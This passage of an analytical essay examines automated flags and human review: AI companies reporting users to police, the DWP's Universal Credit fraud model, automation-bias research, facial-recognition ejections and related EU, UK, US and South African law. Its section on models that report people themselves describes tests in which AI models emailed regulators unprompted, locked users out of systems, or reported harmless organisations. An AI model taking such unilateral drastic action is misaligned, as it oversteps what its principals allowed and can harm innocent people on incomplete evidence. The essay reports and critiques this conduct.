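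OpenAI had other reasons for the change besides the shooting. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before February. But after meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised to strengthen the criteria further, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and regularly reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

### What a lower threshold costs

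Since then, all the legal pressure has been toward reporting more users. By September 2026, people had filed 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). British Columbia announced its own lawsuit later that month. Victims of a missed attacker know they have been harmed and can sue. Someone wrongly reported to the police may never learn who reported them, and would have trouble proving a loss if the police only asked some questions and left. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has good reason to report more people.

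Suppose reviewers read a million violent-sounding conversations, each from a different person, and 100 of those people will carry out an attack.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 40 | 70 |
| Other people reported | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | 17% | 3% |

The looser rule still clears 99.8% of the people who will not attack anyone. But for each additional attacker it finds, the company reports 60 more people who would have hurt nobody. That might be worth it if the police respond to each report with a careful conversation, but much less so if they send armed officers. OpenAI could avoid some of these wrong reports by judging the evidence better, and it consults mental health experts on difficult cases. But if its judgment stays the same, a more flexible rule will add wrong reports.

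OpenAI made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so the published figures don't show how many referrals have been added. The company also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Those numbers would be imperfect measures, since a referral can prevent violence without an arrest, and an arrest does not prove that the referral was right.

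### After a report to the police

One of OpenAI's reports led to a guilty plea. A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, OpenAI alerted the FBI, and local police then visited the woman. She had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, which gave the police evidence independent of ChatGPT to check what the chats seemed to show. In August he admitted three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

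A case in Brazil is harder to judge. OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his conditional release in August. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also got only one side of the conversation. The replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that the user was writing fiction or that the chatbot had encouraged him. Evidence of encouragement might also embarrass OpenAI, which is a reason not to let the company choose what to send.

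Anthropic has also reported users to the police. In September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor flagged the statements, a human review team passed them to the police, and deputies arrested her at home. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting. She said she uses AI like a "diary". Even if she does, the police could still have good reason to check on someone who writes about a shooting and a new gun. Her explanation is more relevant to whether she threatened anybody, because people don't normally write a diary for someone else to read.

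Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, but does not specify when it will report a user. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that the company reported two conversations within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. In one of them, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Any company would report a serious threat against its staff, but Anthropic was also the only party that could see the full conversation and decide what it meant.

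Once prosecutors bring charges, the accused person, unlike a banned user, has a lawyer and a judge, and can ask for the complete chat and the reviewer's notes. But they get this chance only after the arrest, and by then the farmer in Brazil had lost almost two months. If the police close the case without charges, the person may never get a hearing to clear their name.

### Models that report people themselves

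In each of these cases, people at the company decided to go to the police. A model that can send email could contact the authorities without asking anyone. Anthropic described this behaviour in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model. In one test, the model worked inside a fictional drug company, where it found evidence that staff were falsifying clinical trial results. The model, which had instructions to act boldly in keeping with its values, emailed federal regulators on its own initiative.

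According to the system card, the model "frequently" acted this way when it encountered serious wrongdoing, had the right tools and was instructed to take initiative. In some tests it locked users out of their systems. The card gives no reporting rate, and the drug company in its example was guilty, so the example doesn't show how the model would treat an innocent company. Anthropic warned that the behaviour could go wrong if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

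Later in 2025, Anthropic used Petri, its automated safety-testing tool, to test 14 models from several companies, this time including cases of harmless conduct. Some models still tried to report an organisation for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The researchers suggested that the models were following the pattern of a whistleblower story more than weighing the harm. The models made these errors even though the innocent explanation was obvious, which it rarely is in real cases.

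Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged a wider range of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied greatly between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate, while giving it a more complicated task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. A company could not rely on one published rate for a model, since a few words in its own instructions might change that rate. Because the scenarios were built around misconduct, they are better evidence of how often models report guilty people than of how often they would report innocent ones.

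A better test would use pairs of cases. In both, the model might see an employee delete the records of three patients who had bad side effects in a drug trial. In one version the employee is hiding the side effects, and in the other a letter in a different folder shows that the records were duplicates. Researchers would publish how often the model reported the employee in each version, and how often it looked for the letter before it acted.

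### Should a model ever go to the authorities?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Anthropic gives its reasons: it does not think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from an AI. The constitution also urges caution about drastic action in general, because Claude often sees only part of a situation, may not know about a legitimate reason or an investigation already under way, and usually cannot verify what it reads. Someone could plant false evidence to provoke Claude into acting. Because many copies run at once, the same mistake could recur in many places.

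There is a serious case for letting an AI model report wrongdoing to outside authorities. If a company's managers are falsifying safety data, raising the problem with them only warns them, and they can finish the work with a different model. Patients may then die because the model, the only witness outside the fraud, did not report it. Many people would think a human employee in that position was right to go to the regulator, and might blame one who did not. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that its rule against such reporting can mean falling short of how an exemplary professional would behave, and that such reporting could be acceptable in principle after other options had failed.

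The argument depends on how often the model would be right. Suppose a model works on ten million business tasks, and 1,000 of them involve serious fraud. If it reported 80% of the frauds and only one in 1,000 of the innocent tasks, it would send regulators 800 correct accusations and about 10,000 wrong ones. A human employee usually comes across far fewer cases and can spend weeks checking one. Until tests show a much lower rate of wrong reports, Anthropic's rule seems the better choice, although it will sometimes leave a real crime unreported.

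A company can also give the model someone to report to. The constitution allows Claude to use a reporting channel if someone with the authority to approve it has done so. A hospital could direct its AI system to send concerns about trial data to an independent ethics office, which could check the records before accusing anyone. This would not help if the people who chose the channel were committing fraud themselves.

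The person accused would be in a weak position if a model emailed a regulator directly. They might not know about the email, and the regulator could not question the model like a human witness, because the model might answer differently when asked again. If the accusation was wrong, the developer could blame the company's instructions, and the company could blame the model. If the model had instead asked the employee why the three patients were missing, the employee could have sent the letter about the duplicate records.

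## Whether human reviewers correct the flag

Human review helps a wrongly flagged person only if the reviewer can recognise the mistake and is willing to reverse it, yet organisations that flag people often defend themselves simply by saying that a human makes the final decision. Correcting a mistake is harder for a reviewer who knows what the automated system concluded. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions therefore hides the flag from the staff who review cases in one of its fraud checks.

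### Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until their first payment arrives. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, explains that requests scored as high-risk go to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or refuses the advance.

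The employee does not see the score or know that a model referred the case. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model scored as low-risk, so a case in the queue is not necessarily suspicious. This gives reviewers good reason to keep an open mind if half the cases are random, but if only one in fifty is, they will soon learn that nearly every case is there because something looked wrong. Outsiders can't check the proportion because DWP withheld the model's frequency of use from its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

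Hiding the flag has a drawback for claimants too. An employee who doesn't know about the model can't tell a refused claimant what triggered the flag. The claimant can appeal in the usual way or apply again, but can't separately challenge the model's part in the decision.

When staff approved a high-risk request, the median delay was one day, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had selected. DWP used to routinely put flagged claims on hold while officials investigated, but stopped after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. One day is a short wait for most people, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

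### What "three times better" leaves out

DWP's main evidence for the model is that staff found fraud 2.9 times as often among the requests it flagged as high-risk as in a control sample. This ratio does not show what share of the flagged requests were fraudulent. If staff refused 2% of the control requests, they refused about 6% of the flagged ones, and DWP paid the other 94%. If they refused 25% of the control requests, they refused about 73% of the flagged ones.

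An official estimate puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If 7.5% of the control requests were fraudulent, the model's precision would be about 22%. This figure is rough because the estimate measures money rather than requests and leaves out any fraud that DWP stopped before paying.

The control sample needs a better explanation. DWP writes that it combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half and half, the model could not do more than about twice as well as the sample, because half the sample would be its own flags. DWP presumably took the same fraction of each group or adjusted the results afterwards, but it does not say which.

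A bigger problem is that DWP counts every refusal of a flagged request as a correct referral. Suppose the model flags 1,000 requests, of which 200 are fraudulent:

| | Careful reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests refused | 160 | 190 |
| Honest requests refused | 40 | 400 |
| All refusals | 200 | 590 |
| Precision by DWP's method | 20% | 59% |

The true precision is 20% in both columns. The deferential reviewer refuses ten times as many honest people, which makes the model appear almost three times as precise. Hiding the flag from reviewers limits this effect, because a reviewer who is too strict will also refuse honest people in the control sample. It doesn't help when the model and the reviewer make the same mistake, such as wrongly treating claimants with foreign documents as suspicious. DWP also trains the model on the outcomes of past requests, so the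 model can learn from wrong refusals, as Amsterdam's could from its investigators' mistakes.

DWP compared groups by how often the model referred them and how often staff then refused the advance. A value of 2.00 in the table would mean twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
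| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the hardest to defend. The model refers them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff refuse a much smaller share of their referrals. Staff refuse about the same share of referrals for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model treats these two groups alike when measured by precision, provided the refusals are correct. But a non-UK national is more than twice as likely to face a needless check, which is the kind of unfairness Amsterdam tried to remove. DWP judged the concerns about discrimination minimal, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences. It had too little data on flagged claimants to test for differences by race, sex or disability.

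Over three years, staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, or roughly 2,300 a year. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a letter from DWP's top official, which says these refusals directly saved less than £5 million. The yearly refusals are equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances DWP pays each year. The number of refusals isn't enough to calculate the model's precision, since 2,300 refusals could come from 3,000 referrals or 30,000. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the small savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. The letter credits DWP's controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud indirectly, but those controls include much more than the model.

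### The test on claim reviews

In early 2025 DWP's top official told MPs that it was working on more models, for undeclared partners, self-employment and savings, The Stack reported. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, and what share of the referrals were upheld. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures. The advances model does refer requests to staff, so DWP seems not to count their checks as investigations.

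The following month, news emerged that DWP was testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether a claim is accurate. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions, but that researchers fear the model could disadvantage some claimants.

A review can do harm whatever staff decide. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a claimant describes how repeated reviews affected her. DWP carried them out although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. A correct decision would not have spared her the reviews, whatever led DWP to choose her claim.

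This also makes it harder to copy the safeguard from the advances model. DWP has to put randomly chosen people through the same process to hide which claims a model has picked. That may mean an extra day's wait for an advance, but for a case review it means imposing the whole review on people whom nobody suspects.

### Experiments on deference

A reviewer who agrees with a correct flag may have thought about it carefully or not at all. To detect deference to the flag, researchers need to know the right answer or compare people who saw the flag with people who did not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on the EU's human oversight rules, points out that proving automation bias in a real case is similarly difficult, because someone must first establish what the unbiased decision would have been.

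Laboratory studies probably overstate how often professionals defer to automated systems. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online platform, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The studies that did find a bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it.

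Courts provide some evidence from real decisions. In a randomised trial described in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a judge received recommendations from a risk assessment tool in some cases but not others. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail, which a defendant must pay to stay out of jail before trial, more accurate. The researchers also estimated that the risk score or a language model would have done worse than the judge, so following the tool more closely would not have helped. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, concludes that this advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

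Reviewers who don't simply obey a system may still fail to correct its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission research group, had earlier reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice. Both findings can be true, because people can reject most advice without rejecting unfair advice more often than fair advice. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). In this experiment, fixing the system reduced bias more than relying on reviewers to notice it.

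Some flags are much easier to check, such as those for mispronunciation, which a reviewer can settle by listening. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers examined 120 AI-generated video ads, with flags from several AI models on the screen. They rejected 153 of the 187 flags (82%) raised by the model that checked pronunciation. For 60 of the ads, the study also compared reviews with the flags visible and hidden. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the flags and 2.9 minutes without. A study of five people reviewing ads is weak evidence about welfare officials, but it suggests that reviewers need more time if they take flags seriously.

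The most encouraging experiment involved American child protection workers, who have only minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases and about 170 workers, who decided in teams. In some cases the team could consult a machine-learning model's score from 1 to 20 for the child's predicted risk of being placed in foster care within two years. Children in those cases later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group.

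The teams carried out about as many investigations as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they did not achieve this by following the score. They shifted their attention towards children who were more likely to come to harm, and their notes suggest that they spent more time discussing facts the model lacked, such as a recent change in the family. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, although Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the model would have alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the model decide was neither legal nor practical.

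These workers had information the model lacked, and they understood what went into its score. A reviewer who sees only the records behind the flag can add much less, and experience may not make up for that. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI. With a higher-quality one, they did worse than inexperienced colleagues, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Reviewers could also become less attentive as a monitor improves. At 90% precision, one flag in ten is wrong, but at 99% a reviewer may check a hundred flags before seeing a wrong one.

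### What workload and blame do

A reviewer who needs 4.1 minutes per case can check about 100 in a seven-hour day. If a manager expects 200, the reviewer has to skip some of the checking, and accepting the flag is usually the fastest way to finish a case. To reverse it, the reviewer may have to look for missing records, phone the person or write a justification. Telling staff to use their own judgment will not change much if they don't have time to do so.

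Blame can make deference a sensible choice for the reviewer even when it is bad for the people under review. Let *M* be the blame a reviewer expects for approving a fraudulent claim, *W* the blame for refusing an honest one, and *p* the chance that the claim is fraudulent. Refusing is safer for the reviewer when:

$$pM > (1-p)W, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{W}{M+W}$$

If a missed fraud brings nine times as much blame as a wrong refusal, the reviewer is safer refusing anyone whose chance of fraud is above 10%. Among people with an 11% chance, 89 of every 100 refused would be honest. This imbalance in blame is likely in welfare work, since an auditor may find the missed fraud years later, while an honest person who gives up never appears in the reviewer's record. A visible flag increases the blame for a missed fraud, because the file will show that the reviewer overruled a warning.

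Blame can also push reviewers towards approval. After the Dutch childcare scandal, officials reportedly avoided using a record that might have counted against parents' compensation claims because they feared seeming unfair again. Managers can reduce the imbalance by following up wrong refusals as carefully as missed frauds. Shared decisions may also help, since the score in the child protection trial improved equity more when teams were larger.

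### The wrong shopper at Sainsbury's

On 7 November 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Bromley, south London, ordered Monia Indge to leave. Security guards escorted her out without explaining why, and she was banned from the chain's stores nationwide. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that a facial recognition system had produced an alert about somebody else, and that an employee had mistaken Indge for that person.

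The system, Facewatch, compares shoppers' faces with a database of people accused of theft or aggression. Facewatch said the system had correctly flagged the person it was looking for, and that the human check had failed. Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal cancer, had to scan a code on a poster in the shop window to find out who to contact. She spent several days trying to get answers from both companies. Sainsbury's took ten days to apologise and offered her a £150 voucher.

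In an earlier case, *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* (Donaldson, 2026) reported in February that staff had ejected Warren Rajah, mistakenly believing that the facial recognition system had flagged him. On 6 August, staff in Dulwich removed Matt Arnold, who had just scanned his loyalty card. Sainsbury's suspended the system in that store while it investigated, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. But on 24 October, staff in Canada Water told another innocent man, Oleh Sinkevych, to leave and refused to explain why.

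Sainsbury's says the system is 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager must review every potential match, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026). Even if both statements are true, Indge could still have been thrown out. After the manager confirms that the camera image matches the database, someone must find the right person in the shop, and the software's accuracy figure does not cover that step.

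Sinkevych believes the software leads staff to "switch off their own judgement". That is plausible, because an employee who knows that a suspected thief is in the shop may need less evidence to accuse someone. But shop staff can misidentify people without software too, and four reported cases don't show whether the alerts make this more common. Either way, a simple remedy would be for a second employee to compare the shopper with the image in the alert before anyone approaches them. Staff could also tell the shopper what the accusation is and listen to the answer. Staff gave Indge and Sinkevych no explanation. They told Arnold about an alleged incident earlier that week, but still made him leave. Facewatch accepted that it shares responsibility for making the human check work.

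### Four ways to make reviews more independent

Some of the experiments compared people who saw a flag or score with people who did not, so they provide evidence about blind review. The case for the other three designs below is based mostly on reasoning.

In a blind review, like DWP's, the reviewer does not know about the flag and so cannot defer to it, but also loses any useful information in it. The child protection teams, for example, did better because they could see the score. An agency can keep some of that information by hiding the score but showing the evidence behind it. A reviewer who sees that a payroll record conflicts with a claim can check whose record it is, without knowing that a model estimated an 80% chance of fraud.

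The agency could instead have reviewers record a provisional decision, with reasons, before they see the flag. They may then change the decision, again giving reasons. This lets reviewers use the information in the flag and leaves a record of its influence. If they often switch from approval to refusal without citing new evidence, they are probably deferring to the flag. The method takes longer, and some reviewers will stick to their first answer even when the flag is right. The queue also needs some unflagged cases, or reviewers will know from the start that every case has a flag.

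Seeded test cases measure mistakes more directly. The agency gives the reviewer cases whose answers it already knows, including some in which an innocent person was flagged, and counts how many the reviewer gets right. Good test cases are hard to make because the agency must be sure of the answer and reviewers may recognise an invented file. Old cases settled by a thorough investigation, with the names and dates changed, would be more convincing.

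Tracking each reviewer's reversals is the cheapest option, since most agencies already have the data. It can expose someone who never reverses a flag or closes cases within seconds. But a healthy-looking reversal rate can hide poor judgment. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 flags, 20 of which are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags reversed | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
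| Right flags reversed | 2 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| All reversals | 20 | 20 |

Reviewers A and B reverse the same share of flags, but A corrects nearly all the mistaken ones while B does no better than chance. Only test cases or a careful second review would reveal the difference. A target for reversals would make the reversal rate an even worse measure of accuracy, because a reviewer could meet it by reversing the flags that take the least work.

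Reversal rates are more informative if the agency assigns cases to reviewers at random. If one reviewer then reverses 5% of flags and another 25%, and both have checked enough cases to rule out chance, at least one flagged person in five would get a different result depending on the reviewer. The rates don't show which reviewer is right, but the agency can check by sending a sample of both reviewers' cases to someone who doesn't know what either decided.

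## Legal rights to reasons, evidence and a human decision

The law often treats a decision differently if a person took part in it. In the EU, the main right to contest an automated decision applies only when a computer made it alone. That right can therefore depend on whether a caseworker who approves nearly every flag counts as having taken part. Courts in the United States and South Africa have instead judged whether the whole procedure was fair.

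### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers simple rules and data matches as well as learned models. The National Law Review describes it as a ban with exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it.

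Under the first two exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A welfare agency would normally rely on the third, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not list these safeguards, so a claimant's rights depend partly on national law.

An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. But the person affected usually sees only the final letter, and can't tell how carefully the employee reviewed the case.

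### When a score counts as the decision

A German bank refused a loan to a person known in court papers as OQ after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The score was a statistical estimate of how likely OQ was to repay. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

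The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's observation that a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its reasoning that, without this rule, there would be a "lacuna in legal protection". The bank that made the final decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have been responsible for any decision.

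Suppose a software company's learned model flags welfare claims for fraud, and a caseworker stops the benefit in 97 of every 100 flagged cases. By the Court's reasoning, the flag probably counts as the decision, even though a caseworker signs every letter. The agency would have a weak defence if it argued that the caseworker agrees so often because the flags are usually right. The ruling is based on how much the outcome depends on the score, not on whether the bank was wise to follow it.

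A high rate of agreement with the model does not by itself prove that the caseworker deferred to it, so a court would also want to know how long the caseworker spent on each case and which records they opened. If the agency runs the model itself, there is no second company to blame, so a court would only have to decide whether the caseworker's involvement was real.

| What happens after the flag | Is the flag an automated decision under Article 22? |
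|---|---|
| Software stops the benefit | Yes |
| A caseworker almost always stops it | Probably |
| A caseworker decides without seeing the flag | Probably not |
| An investigation begins | Unclear: it depends on how seriously the investigation affects the person |

National law can restrict these rights where necessary and proportionate, for example to investigate crime, so the rights can coexist with bans on tipping off bank customers.

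### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In the resulting case against the credit assessor, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this phrase means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.

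Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is a sufficient explanation, because the customer could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. It also ruled that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling the information a trade secret. If there is a dispute, the company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

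In the earlier example, an agency stopped a woman's benefit because of someone else's wages. Telling her "our system found an elevated risk" would not meet this standard. A better explanation would be: "A payroll record shows that you earned €900 at a bakery in March. Without it, we would not have flagged your claim." If she had never worked at a bakery, she would immediately know what was wrong.

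### Newer rules in the EU and Britain

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies even if a person makes the final decision. It sets duties for high-risk uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits and assessing creditworthiness:

- People with the training and authority to overrule the system must oversee it, and must be able to stay alert to automation bias.
- The organisation must tell people that it is using the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
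- Someone who suffers from a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2, 2027. On that timetable, people flagged in December 2026 cannot yet rely on them. The right to an explanation is not in the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which that chapter defines, so it probably has little effect for now.

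The creditworthiness category excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A customer whose bank closes an account over suspected fraud may therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act, although Article 22 can still apply. The public benefits category has no such exception, but an agency could argue that a model which only picks claims for investigation does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. The Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, regardless of the harm they cause, so systems like Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

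The EU's platform work directive gives stronger protection to couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, whereas Facebook users can demand human involvement only after a ban. Workers can also ask for an explanation of a decision even if an automated system only supported it, and the company must answer a request for review within two weeks. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, workers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

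Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by computer alone, though stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. The change gives the person affected more of the responsibility for challenging a decision, since they have to object after it is made.

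The British law also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". That wording should make it harder to rely on token approval by a person, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Suspensions like those in HMRC's child benefit scheme would be hard to classify, because staff formally made each decision but the procedure left them little to decide.

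### A benefit stopped before a hearing

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. People whose benefits a government agency stops can rely on the constitutional right to due process, which does not bind private companies such as Meta. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding what procedure the government owes someone:

- how important the thing at stake is to the person;
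- how likely the current procedure is to take it away wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefit without a prior hearing. The Court allowed this because the benefit did not depend on financial need, the decision rested largely on medical reports, and Eldridge could get a hearing and back payments later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials could stop welfare payments to people in severe need.

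The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about which total to use when calculating the error rate. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the appealed decisions, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court concluded that such figures are rarely enough to judge whether a procedure is fair.

The woman with the wrong payroll record would have a better case than Eldridge if she needs the benefit for food and rent. A match on names is also less reliable than a medical report, and showing her the record before the benefit stops is a cheap way to catch the mistake. The third factor depends on how many other flags are wrong. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people who each receive $300 a week, and considers giving them two weeks to respond before it stops their payments:

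| | 60% of flags wrong | 5% of flags wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people the delay could protect | 600 | 50 |
| Payments they would otherwise miss | $360,000 | $30,000 |
| Extra payments to people who are not entitled | $240,000 | $570,000 |

The agency may recover some of the extra payments, and $600 matters far more to a family without savings than to the state. Even so, the case for waiting is much stronger in the first column. To weigh the factors properly, a court needs a good estimate of how often the flags are wrong. The court might also require only notice and a chance to reply in writing instead of a full hearing. Even a strong due process argument may not lead to compensation, as the Michigan plaintiffs found when the officials they had sued received immunity.

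### South Africa's automated checks on social grants

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults with little or no income. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), it was the country's first large social grant to be fully digital. The welfare agency uses fixed automated checks, not a learned model. It searches for applicants in government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and asks their banks how much money they have received. The income limit is R624 a month.

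In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the Gauteng High Court struck down the regulations behind both checks in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after they should have been removed. The bank check treated every deposit as income, so an applicant would go over the limit if a neighbour deposited R700 for the applicant to buy the neighbour's medicine. Twala noted that the agency's own reports had described the bank check as a blunt instrument.

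An appeal could not correct that mistake because the regulation barred applicants from submitting new evidence. The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala remedied this by deleting the word "not" from the regulation, so that applicants "may" submit new evidence.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the government tightened the rules in April 2022. The automated checks do not explain the whole fall, because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 before raising it to R624. Twala agreed that the state needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that it was using these checks to save money by excluding people who qualified.

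This challenge relied on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance, so the applicants did not have to show that a computer had made each decision alone, as they would have under Article 22. Two organisations brought the case in the public interest, so the ruling could also help people who had never appealed.

The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That estimate is for paying a larger grant to more people, not for checking applications more carefully. The judges questioned whether the online-only system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

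According to Roberts (2026), the organisations that brought the case called a 33% error rate in the database checks and the rejection of 99% of appeals a "massive red flag". The rejection rate is poor evidence that nearly all the original decisions were right, because people could not submit the documents that would have shown a mistake.

Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not given its judgment on 25 November. An appeal normally suspends an order like Twala's, so the roughly eight million people who receive the grant and those who have been refused it are still waiting to learn which rules will apply.

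### Why a true explanation can miss the mistake

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice suggested what is called a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €5,000 more". Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examined whether these explanations help people contest decisions. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, but many can be true of the same decision, and most of them may be useless for finding an error.

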